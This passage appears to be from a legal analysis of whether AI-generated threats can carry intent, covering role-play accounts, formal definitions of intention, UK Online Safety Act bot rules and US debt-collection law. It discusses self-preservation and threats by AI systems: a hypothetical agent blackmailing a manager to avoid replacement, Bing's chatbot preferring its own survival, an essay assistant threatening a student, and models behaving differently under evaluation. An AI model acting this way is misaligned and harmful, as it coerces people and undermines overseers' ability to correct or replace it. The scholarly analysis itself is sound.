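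Making legal protection depend on human authorship also raises a practical problem. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, points out that ordinary text rarely shows whether a person wrote it, a model generated it or the two worked together. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Under such a rule, platforms might demand proof of identity from everyone. Branum accepts that a court can often determine authorship in a single case by examining the prompts and edits, so her objection is stronger against a general rule for online speech than against asking who wrote one threatening email.

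### The case that the model is playing a part

Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a model literally has intentions, but they give more weight to the characters it produces. Bing's chatbot told von Hagen that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". They explain this as role-play. The training text is full of characters who want to survive, including artificial ones that turn on people to protect themselves, and the conversation led the model to play such a character. In their view, the character appears to have goals, but the underlying model has none and does not adopt characters to serve a hidden purpose.

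*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much particular training passages contributed to a model's answers. It examined several replies in which an early AI assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI, for example when the conversation turned to shutting it down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages were largely science fiction about humanlike machines, often ones that wanted to preserve themselves. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating its training text. They also noted that role-play could come from very different mechanisms, from stitching phrases together to detailed planning on the character's behalf, although they thought planning rather implausible for the models of 2023.

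Shanahan and colleagues suggest distinguishing kinds of role-play by regenerating a model's answer several times. If the model is making up a fact, its answers will vary widely, whereas a model playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving the same wrong answer. The same method could work for threats. If the hostile assistant threatens the student once in ten thousand attempts and corrects her commas in the rest, the conversation has not established a hostile character, but a situation that produces the blackmail email in most attempts has established one.

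On the role-play account, a model's threat is still a threat and can still do harm. An actor who plays a villain on stage threatens nobody, because everyone present knows it is a play. But a practical joker who phones a stranger in the voice of a kidnapper has made a threat, and being in character is no defence. A court can convict the joker because there is a person behind the voice who knew how the call would sound. On the role-play account, there is no such person behind the model's character, and the character itself can't be prosecuted.

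Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before they are trained further to act as assistants. They said it was unclear how well their account applied after that training, and that the line between the model and its characters might start to break down. They also cited research in which some further training made models express more desire for self-preservation. The products people use now have all been trained further to act as assistants, and much of that training is aimed at completing long tasks. Training a system to pursue goals makes it harder to describe the system as merely playing a character that has them.

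### Intent as a reason for acting

Functional intent means goal-directed behaviour that an observer can test, so it avoids the question of what, if anything, it is like to be a model. The formal definitions start from the idea that a person intends the results without which they would have acted differently.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates intention with a murder. Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance, and knows that Sibella will be at the same table. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it could not affect whether Sibella died. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not hers.

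The simple version fails when Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would plant it even if it could not affect one of them, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if already settled, would leave the agent with no further reason to act. Every outcome in that set counts as intended.

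Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition for AI systems. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been certain to produce the same outcome. In symbols, the agent does *a* and intends outcome *o* if there is an alternative *b* such that

value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed.

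The value is an expected value, averaged over whatever the agent is uncertain about. The full definition also uses the smallest set of outcomes and the circumstances in which the agent brings them about.

One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway. The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

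Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in the earlier definition, which allowed an agent to intend something it could not influence. They imagine an app that picks videos to keep people watching. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app on, which it cannot bring about. The earlier definition implied that the app intended people to watch only in this case. Under the new one, it intends them to watch when its choice of videos keeps them watching.

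### The blackmailing agent, step by step

To apply the definition, suppose that staying in service is worth 10 to the blackmailing agent, that its training gives sending a threat a value of −1, and that the manager will cancel the replacement if and only if he receives the threat. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning depends only on their order. Sending the threat is worth 9 in total and silence is worth 0, so the agent sends it. The next step is to guarantee one outcome at a time and see whether silence becomes at least as good.

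| Outcome guaranteed even if the agent stays silent | Value of silence | Does the agent intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager cancels the replacement | 10 | Yes |
| The manager believes he will be exposed unless he cancels | 10 | Yes |
| The manager loses sleep | 0 | No |
| The board never learns about the degree | 0 | No |

The second row matters most for threat law. If the manager already believed that he would be exposed, he would cancel and the agent would not need to write to him. The agent therefore intends him to believe the threat, as a means of staying in service. His sleepless night is a side effect, like Alice's car. The table does not show whether the agent would inform the board if he refused, but that doesn't matter here, because a bluff would give the same results.

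Nobody can look up these values inside a real model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and switches to another course of action only when that is strictly better. At best, real models roughly meet these conditions.

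An experimenter who controls the mailbox could run this test on the blackmailing agent. In one set of runs, an email tells the agent that the company has already cancelled the replacement. In another, a colleague has already told the manager that he will be exposed unless he cancels it. A control set adds an email about something irrelevant, such as the canteen. If the agent blackmails the manager in, say, 60 of 100 ordinary runs and 58 of 100 control runs, but in only 2 of 100 runs where the replacement is already cancelled, then preventing the replacement was very probably its reason for the blackmail.

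### What happened when researchers tried this on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Posing as a user who feared a heart attack, they asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

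They also instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so stopping depended on the right word, not just any reply. When they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. An agent that uses fear to get a cancellation follows the same pattern of choosing a means to reach an end.

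Another test was less clear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues give other explanations: the model may not have recognised the instructions as being for C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have shifted the balance between its training to be helpful and its training to avoid harm.

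The same problem could affect the blackmail test. An email about the cancelled replacement changes the story as well as the outcome, and a model continuing a thriller may drop the blackmail because the plot no longer needs it. Varying the wording of the email would show whether one phrase caused the change, but no number of variations would distinguish an agent that wants to stay in service from a very consistent performance of one. This distinction doesn't matter for the definition, but for someone who thinks, with Atkinson and colleagues, that intention requires a conscious self, the test leaves open whether the model intended the threat.

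### The hostile assistant and the problem of recklessness

The hostile assistant's message has no obvious purpose, so the experimenter has to guess what it was meant to achieve, perhaps frightening the student or ending the conversation. To test the first guess, the experimenter could add to the conversation that the student is already terrified of the assistant. If the assistant still writes the threat just as often, frightening her was not its reason.

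This test might be impractical, because if the threat appears once in ten thousand attempts, detecting a change would take an enormous number of runs. A remark about being terrified is also likely to change the reply simply by triggering the model's safety training. The most likely finding is that no outcome explains the message, in which case the assistant did not intend to threaten her in the functional sense.

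That finding would not end a legal inquiry, because recklessness is enough in many threat cases. The definition from Ward and colleagues captures what lawyers call direct intent, in which the person wants the result or needs it as a means. It omits indirect intent, which covers side effects the person knows are almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance doesn't need the passengers to die, but the law treats him as a murderer. Recklessness requires even less. A model could fail every test for functional intent and still have represented internally that the student would be frightened.

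If asked how a student would react to the message, any good model would predict that she would be frightened. But that answer doesn't show that the model used this prediction when it wrote the threat. If it didn't, the model would be negligent at most.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness, comes closer to this and doesn't depend on intention. It starts with how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, then reduces that figure if the alternative was burdensome. If the threat has an 80% chance of frightening the student, an ordinary correction of her essay has none, and the correction is no more burdensome than the threat, the score is 0.8.

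The probabilities can be the agent's own or those it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second kind for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. For a chatbot, using its own probabilities would make the measure resemble recklessness, but nobody knows how to determine them reliably. Using the probabilities it should have had makes the measure easy to calculate and turns it into a negligence standard, which no longer depends on anything inside the chatbot.

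### Factors and scores

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent to decide who is bound, who is to blame and who bears a risk, and has never treated it simply as a description of someone's state of mind. In one well-known American case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

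They reject the idea that AI conduct can have no bearing on intent because machines lack minds. (Ayres and Balkin, for example, describe AI programs as agents without intentions.) They equally reject making AI systems legal persons. A court should ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional makes sense for the particular legal purpose, and they propose five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** whether the system chose its own means, and how far its conduct went beyond its instructions.
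- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective and adapted when it met obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional engagement.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct why it acted as it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it operates in a high-risk field or among vulnerable people, such as children.

To test persistence, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged the task with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it succeeded more often under the most severe sabotage than under the mildest, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and tried something new. Courts often infer purpose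 from this kind of adaptation in people.

The experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing a goal it was given. It provides less evidence about harmful means that nobody suggested, which are the troubling part of the blackmail case. In a closer test, the manager would ignore the first email. If the agent then wrote again in stronger terms, or approached a different executive, its persistence would be evidence about the threat itself.

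The factors also mix evidence that conduct had a purpose (autonomy and persistence) with reasons for not letting anyone escape responsibility (opacity and deployment context). The hostile assistant's message seems to have had no purpose, but opacity would favour treating it as intentional because it is unexplained, and deployment context would do the same because the student may be a child. Gervais and Nay accept that a system might meet the threshold in a civil claim but not in a criminal case. In a criminal case, a court should give little weight to factors that don't bear on purpose.

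Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure intent-like behaviour before anything goes wrong. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (an average below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). They suggest tighter supervision at higher levels and note that developers can lower a system's score by limiting its memory, planning or use of tools.

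A rater might give the blackmailing agent 4 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 4 for volition, 2 for temporal commitment and 4 for coherence. The average is 3.4, which is level 3. One more point on foresight or temporal commitment would raise it to 3.6 and level 4, so two raters who differ by a single point could assign different levels. Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not validated the test, that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and that a system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it.

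Even a validated score would describe the system and not the message. If the same model ran both the mailbox and the essay checker, a high score would show that it could plan a threat, but not that it had planned the one the student received. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis, comes closer to what a court needs because it proposes numerical measures of a system's agency and intention and uses them to examine a particular past incident. The method relies on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, which is much harder to build for an office full of people than for a simple simulation.

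### Inferring intent from conduct

What a model writes before it acts can be misleading evidence of intent, even when it writes "I can use the affair as leverage" and then sends the email. The experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, and it could also include a motive that had no effect. Behavioural tests are better evidence because they don't rely on the model's account of itself. The written reasoning is still useful for deciding which outcomes to test.

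A more serious problem is that a model's apparent intentions can change with its prompt. GPT-4 pursued bananas because its prompt included an instruction to do so, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a different name. People's intentions also depend on circumstances, but a person who threatens a neighbour on Monday is recognisably the same person on Tuesday, with the same grudge. A model may have no grudge outside the conversation. It is still possible to ask whether a model intended a particular threat, since the legal question is also about intent at the moment of speaking. But the answer applies to the model together with its prompt and tools, and may not hold for the same model with different ones.

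Supporters of functional intent can fairly reply that nobody observes human intentions either. Juries infer them from what people did, what they knew and what they stood to gain. The blackmailing agent's email would be strong evidence of intent if a human had sent it, and no human prosecution could meet a requirement to observe intent directly. But jurors can take for granted that a human defendant is capable of wanting money. Whether a model can want anything is part of the dispute, and similar conduct could come from imitation, so the inference is weaker for a model. A well-controlled test of the kind described above would strengthen it. Investigators can rarely test a human defendant this way because they can't repeat the crime under controlled conditions.

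Gervais and Nay also point to companies, which have no minds and can still be convicted of crimes. Atkinson and colleagues reject a similar comparison in their argument about free speech, because a company consists of people and acts through them. Courts also find a company's mental state in its people. According to Gervais and Nay, they either add together what several employees knew or treat one person's state of mind as the company's. The example of companies therefore does little to show that a model has intent of its own. It better supports treating a model's conduct as that of the people who run it, which is how Gervais and Nay use it.

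## Can the mental state come from a person behind the system?

Courts find a company's state of mind in its people, and they could likewise look to the people behind an AI system. This approach is called attribution, and it treats one party's conduct or mental state as another's. It avoids the dispute about whether a model can intend anything, but it works only if someone behind the system had the state of mind that the offence requires. In the United Kingdom, for example, Parliament has written an express attribution rule for bots.

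### The British rule on bots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media sites and search engines to deal with illegal content. Content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, so a moderator has to ask a simplified version of the question a criminal court asks. Under section 192, the platform must have "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of the offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

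Two provisions adapt this test to machines. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that section 59(12) allows content to amount to an offence even though a bot generated it, but does not let a bot supply the mental element. Section 192(7) addresses the mental element. For content from "a bot or other automated tool", the platform considers the conduct or mental state of the person who controls the bot, if it knows who that is, and otherwise of the person it may assume to be in control.

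Ofcom's June 2026 guidance gives the reason: "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences." The platform can judge the content without knowing the controller's name, just as it can judge a hacker's post without knowing who hacked the account. Its judgement only obliges it to take the content down and does not make the controller guilty of anything.

Suppose a man programs a bot to answer every post by a local councillor with "We're coming to your house tonight to kill you." The rule works well here because he chose the words and the target, and his wish to frighten her is as easy to infer as if he had typed each message himself. The same would be true if he had an AI model vary the wording. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an "innocent agent", meaning a blameless intermediary such as a young child, as having committed it personally.

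Ofcom tells platforms to treat someone else's repost of the bot's message as new content and to consider the state of mind of the person who reposted it. A student who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's threat in order to complain about it therefore commits no offence.

### When no controller foresaw the threat

Ofcom defines a bot as software "programmed by a person to carry out a specific or predefined task". Its examples include posting weather forecasts and answering a brand's customers outside working hours. The controller's purpose is usually obvious from a task like that, but much less obvious from what an AI agent does, because the agent chooses many of the steps itself. Winston Taylor suggests that ascribing intent is more convincing where a chatbot follows fixed rules than where its responses are less predictable.

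Suppose a coding agent, set up like the one in the matplotlib incident, writes on a discussion site that it will have a maintainer beaten up unless he accepts its code. Its operator had told it only to fix bugs and was asleep at the time. A moderator who knows only the account name can assume that the account has an ordinary controller who meant the message, and can remove the post as illegal. Suppose the operator then sends the platform full logs showing that the threat came as a complete surprise. On this evidence, the operator, who is the actual controller, did not intend to frighten anyone and was unaware of the risk. The post is therefore no longer illegal content, though the maintainer has as much reason to be afraid as before. The platform may still remove it under its own terms of use, which can be stricter than the Act, but the Act no longer requires it to.

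The rule works better after the agent's first threat. An operator who has seen the agent threaten one person and leaves it running knows that it may threaten another, and so can be reckless about the next message. In Scotland, where recklessness is usually judged objectively, the operator might be reckless about even the first threat.

It is also unclear who controls a chatbot. A developer trained the model behind the hostile assistant, a deployer wrote its instructions, and the student typed the last message before the threat. If control means giving the system its task, the student controls it, and the platform would have to examine the victim's state of mind. The deployer is a more sensible choice because it can change the instructions or switch the product off, but it wanted an essay checker and had no thought of frightening anyone.

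The Act uses a different test to decide whose content something is. According to Winston Taylor, content counts as a user's own if the user applied the automated tool that generated it, even if the user did not control the tool. A chatbot's threat in a group chat could therefore count as the student's content, while the relevant state of mind could be the company's.

### Which chatbots the Act reaches

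Many chatbots fall outside the Act. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot, not other users; it does not search multiple websites or databases; and it cannot generate pornography.

Even a chatbot on a regulated service may produce unregulated text. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that the duties of social media services concern content that other users may encounter, and they normally can't see a private reply. The duties of search services concern what a search returns, and probably not what the model itself writes. In 2024 Ofcom took the broader view that anything a chatbot produces is user-generated content if one user created the chatbot and others can use it. Rei-Anderson considers this questionable.

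None of the five test cases would normally come under the bot rule. The hostile assistant and the story villain each address one user in private. Services that carry only email or one-to-one live calls are exempt, so the rule doesn't cover the blackmailing agent's message or the debt caller's call. The tenant sends his letter by post. The ordinary criminal law still applies to all five, but it has no equivalent of section 192(7).

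Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them amend almost any part of it to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a share of its content that is. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government wanted the power because the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI.

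Bringing more chatbots into the Act would not by itself solve the problem of unforeseen threats. The new power defines illegal AI-generated content as illegal content that is AI-generated, so a chatbot's message must still amount to an offence, and somebody must have the required mental state. But ministers can also amend any provision that mentions bots, and section 248 names section 59(12) as an example. They could declare that a chatbot's provider is its controller. They could also drop the requirement for a controller's state of mind and rely instead on the message's likely effect on a reasonable person, as Ofcom already lets platforms do for one Scottish offence.

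Ministers had not made any regulations under the power by 8 December 2026, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation, announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. The proposals extend to tools that act on a user's behalf, which would include agents. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The risks they have named include child abuse material, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide, but not threats.

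### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. Companies would also have had to assess and reduce the risks. Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, reported a maximum sentence of five years. For threats, such an offence would move the mental-state question from the message to the decision to supply the chatbot. People make that decision, and they usually leave records of what they knew.

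Lawyers disagree about whether the offence remained in the final Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act makes it an offence to develop or make available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and another firm, Wiggin, agrees. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists new offences for tools that make child abuse images or fake intimate images, but none for chatbots, and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

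Osborne Clarke is almost certainly right. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that on 16 April Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for the offence, asked the Lords to insist on it. The government had instead offered a progress report by the end of the year, which she called "process not action". Section 249 of the final Act requires that report, and an adjacent section contains the power to amend the Online Safety Act. Neither section creates an offence. The other two firms may have been describing the bill as it left the Lords.

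The Act did make it easier to convict companies. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. If a director of the collection company approved false warnings of arrest that amounted to an offence, the company would be guilty too. But the section requires a senior manager to have committed the offence, so it does not apply if none of them had the required state of mind.

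### Reading intent from the design

Under two proposals from 2026, fault depends on the choices people made when they built the system, not on what anyone thought about a particular message.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, reject making AI systems legal persons, a status that could shield the people behind them. They compare their approach with Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but the master answered for the slave's business dealings. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. Otherwise he was liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

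Their framework treats the goals built into a system as evidence of what the people responsible for it intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. A court would then map the causal links between the developer, the deployer, the user and any AI systems involved, and divide responsibility among the people and companies.

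Suppose the collection company trained its debt caller with a reward for every payment and no penalty for lying. Mukherjee and Chang say that a goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence when harm predictably follows, and a goal of maximising payments is similar. A reward for making debtors afraid would be much stronger evidence of intent. If the system had flagged the arrest warning in its logs as likely intimidation, the company could hardly claim that the intimidation was unforeseeable.

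Such a log does not by itself prove recklessness. Mukherjee and Chang argue that it gives the developer "constructive knowledge", which the law attributes to people who should have known something, whether or not they did. That is enough for negligence, but recklessness in American threat cases, and normally in England, requires actual awareness. An email in which managers discuss the flagged calls would be good evidence of awareness, but a log that nobody opened would not. Mukherjee and Chang also want to count what a model has absorbed from its training text. This goes too far, because the training text of a model trained on much of the internet describes almost every kind of harm, so the developer would be treated as able to foresee almost any harm.

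Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, each with its own human decisions. Applied to the debt caller, they look like this:

| Layer | Decision in the debt-caller case |
|---|---|
| 0. Objective | The developer decides what the model will learn to optimise. |
| 1. Training | The developer chooses the examples and feedback. |
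| 2. Deployment | The collection company tells the agent to obtain payment today and decides which safeguards to use. |
| 3. Use | An employee enters the debtor's details and starts the call. |
| 4. Aftercare | The company receives complaints and decides whether to keep the agent running. |

Hilbert grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, using dice as an illustration. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result intends that result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results and their probabilities, but not any particular roll. A language model is like a die with a huge number of sides. Its developer chooses the process that makes some words likelier than others, and can be at fault for that choice even without choosing the words a user receives. In the drafted-letter case, the tenant's intention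 is far more specific than anyone else's, so most of the responsibility is his.

The layers help in deciding whom to investigate, but Hilbert's claim that the chain of human intention never breaks is weaker than it sounds. What a developer intends in training a model to predict the next word has almost nothing to do with threatening a student. Hilbert also argues that when a model blackmails someone to avoid shutdown, this deepens the responsibility of whoever gave it the goal, and quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend "the means you take to your chosen end". But the agent took those means, not the company, which might have been horrified. The company may well have been careless to give an agent an open-ended goal and access to everyone's email, but being careless is different from intending to extort someone.

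Searching for a responsible human can also lead to the wrong person. Mukherjee and Chang report that after a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In the debt-caller case, the equivalent would be the employee who started the call, probably the person with the least influence over what the agent said.

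### Two hundred threats a day

A developer may know that its model sometimes threatens people, and even how often, without knowing when it will happen next. Suppose tests show one threat in every ten million outputs, and the model produces two billion outputs a day. The expected number of threats is

2,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 200 a day,

or 73,000 a year. The rate is invented, but the volume is realistic. Hilbert cites figures of more than 20 billion messages a week for ChatGPT alone.

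If the threats occur independently, there will be between 160 and 240 on nearly every day, and a day without any is practically impossible. Yet the chance that any particular output is a threat is only 0.00001%, so a person who receives 50 replies a day has roughly a 1 in 550 chance of receiving a threat in a year.

Whether the developer is reckless depends first on what counts as its act. If the act is sending one message, the developer falls short of recklessness, because the risk of a threat is tiny and hardly anyone would call it substantial. But a developer that runs the service for a day knows that somebody will receive a threat. If that is the act, the *Model Penal Code* treats the practical certainty as knowledge, which is a more culpable mental state than recklessness.

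There are good reasons to look at the single message. Threat offences concern a communication and how its sender expected people to take it, and nobody at the developer had seen this one or knew who would receive it. A postal service knows that some of the letters it delivers are threats, and a car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but neither is thought reckless about each victim merely for knowing this. Counting by the day would also make guilt depend on the company's size. A small company that ran the same model with the same care but produced only 20,000 outputs a day would expect one threat about every 500 days.

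On the other side, the developer decides whether to run the service, not whether to send each message, so a test applied only to single messages would excuse it however many people the service frightened. A company could even make itself look less culpable by adding millions of harmless outputs. The comparison with the postal service is imperfect too, because the post carries threats that other people wrote, while the developer's own product composes these. Hilbert argues that absolute numbers matter more in law than percentages, and gives the example of aircraft hijacking, which has affected about 0.00005% of American departures. Few people think that is too rare to justify airport security. This is a strong argument for requiring precautions but a weaker one about guilt, since airport security can be required without finding anyone guilty of hijacking.

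Whether the risk was justified matters as well as its size. The Code requires the risk to be both substantial and unjustifiable. The test in English law is whether it was unreasonable to take the risk, so even a very small one might count in England if it was easy to avoid. Suppose a filter would catch three quarters of the threats but wrongly block one harmless output in a thousand. It would stop 150 threats a day but also block about two million harmless replies, some of which people urgently needed. A developer could reasonably decide against using it. If the filter wrongly blocked only one harmless output in ten million, it would stop the same 150 threats while blocking about 200 harmless replies, and a developer who refused to use it would have little excuse.

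More specific knowledge also brings the developer closer to recklessness about an individual message. Suppose it discovers that 160 of the 200 daily threats occur in long, emotional conversations, which account for 800,000 outputs a day. The rate in those conversations is one in 5,000, or 2,000 times the overall rate. Or suppose reviewers have checked the outputs a filter flags and found that nine in ten are real threats. If managers know this and let flagged outputs through because checking them slows the service, they accept a 90% risk each time. Like someone who posts a sealed letter after being told it is probably a threat, they know the risk without having read the message.

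Under present threat offences, a developer who knows only the overall rate at which its system produces threats is therefore probably not reckless about any one message. A developer who ignores a known pattern could be reckless, and one who ignores a reliable warning about a particular output very likely is. A test of actual awareness gives developers an unfortunate reason not to investigate, because a company that never measures its rate of threats is less exposed to liability than one that measures it carefully and reacts slowly.

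A regulator can use an overall rate more easily than a criminal court can. Ofcom already tells platforms to assess risks "on a probabilistic basis" and to judge individual items only when deciding what to take down. A site with livestreaming, for example, must recognise that people may use it to create child abuse material even if it cannot identify a particular stream. Ministers could impose a similar duty on chatbot providers under section 248. But the duty would concern illegal content, and if no controller was reckless, the 200 daily threats would not be illegal content unless ministers also changed the bot rule. Rei-Anderson adds that risk assessments designed for social media may not suit chatbots' unpredictable replies, and that checking for illegal content could mean monitoring private conversations.

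The mental state for blackmail is even harder to attribute to a person behind the system, because extortion requires intent. A developer could know that its agents would send 200 blackmail emails tomorrow, and be badly at fault for letting them run, without intending to extort anyone.

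## Is the reaction of a reasonable listener enough?

A law that depends on intent is hard to apply to a developer who knows that its agents will send blackmail emails but doesn't want them to. One alternative is to ask how a reasonable person would take the message, whatever the AI or anyone behind it intended. Some areas of law already treat threats this way.

### Risky agents without intentions

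Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for objective standards throughout the law of AI. In many areas of law, including free speech and criminal law, liability depends on what the person who caused the harm intended. They say that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If the law kept requiring intent, it might therefore give immunity to people who cause harm through AI programs, and a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a machine.

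Courts have dealt with hidden or missing intentions before. Sometimes they treat a person as having intended a result, whatever the person had in mind. In other cases they ignore intention and apply a standard of conduct, such as the care a reasonable driver would take. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI, though never with the program itself as the defendant. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

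Their main example is a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the chatbot to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and keep updating the system. A warning to users would not excuse careless design.

In the case of the hostile assistant, a court would decide whether a reasonable student would take the message as a threat, and then whether the developer and deployer had taken reasonable care to prevent such messages. It would not have to find that the chatbot had a mind. But if both companies had been careful, nobody would be liable, even though the student had received a threat. So even on this account, the reasonable listener's reaction only identifies the threat, and liability depends on how the companies behaved.

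The proposal to presume intent is the weaker half of the argument. Ayres and Balkin support it with a tort rule that treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. That rule might cover a developer who knows that its system will produce 200 threats a day, but it is poor authority for presuming intent in a program that may know nothing. The danger of immunity is also narrower than it sounds, because the tenant who orders a threatening letter is already liable. Immunity is a problem only when nobody behind the system had the required state of mind.

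### Threats at work and over debts

American labour law judges employers' threats by their likely effect. Whatever its motive, an employer breaks the National Labor Relations Act if it tells workers something that would reasonably tend to coerce them out of joining a union. It may predict that a union would force the plant to close, provided it has objective grounds and the closure would be beyond its control, but saying that it will close the plant to punish workers for unionising is a threat.

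The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 goes further. Its section on harassment or abuse bans debt collectors from any conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse" someone, including threats of violence. The next section, 1692e, bans false and misleading statements. Its fifth paragraph forbids collectors from threatening a step that the law doesn't allow or "that is not intended to be taken".

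Those last words make intention relevant again, but not the same intention as in criminal threat law. A criminal court asks how the speaker expected the words to be understood, whether or not the speaker was bluffing. Section 1692e prohibits the bluff itself, and a collector may threaten to sue only if it has the right to sue and intends to do so.

In *Bentley v. Great Lakes Collection Bureau* (1993), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this clause to computer-generated letters about a debt of $483.43. The collection agency's computer sent a standard letter for every new account, telling the debtor that the creditor had instructed the agency to use "whatever legal means is necessary". The creditor had given no such instruction. A second letter told Diane Bentley that someone had referred her account "to my desk" for a decision, but no person had received the account or was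 about to decide anything.

The judges looked at the agency's contract and practices rather than asking what the computer intended. The contract forbade the agency to threaten a lawsuit without written permission. The agency employed no lawyers licensed in Connecticut, where the case arose, and even when clients asked its advice, it recommended suing on only about 1% of accounts. The judges concluded that there was almost no chance of a lawsuit over this debt, so nobody intended to carry out the threat. The agency's degree of fault could affect the damages but not whether it had broken the law.

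A court could assess a voice agent's statements in the same way, by comparing them with what the company had the right to do and usually did. The comparison would be less reliable if the agent could file lawsuits itself, because it might not do what the company usually did.

| What the voice agent tells the debtor | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| "Officers will arrest you tomorrow unless you pay today." | Unlawful, because a collector normally has no power to have someone arrested over an unpaid consumer debt |
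| "We will sue you on Monday," when the company hardly ever sues | Unlawful, because the company doesn't intend to sue |
| "We will sue you on Monday," when its lawyers have the papers ready | Lawful if the debt is real and the company has the right to sue |
| "Your file is on my desk and I have to decide today." | Unlawful if nobody is deciding anything |
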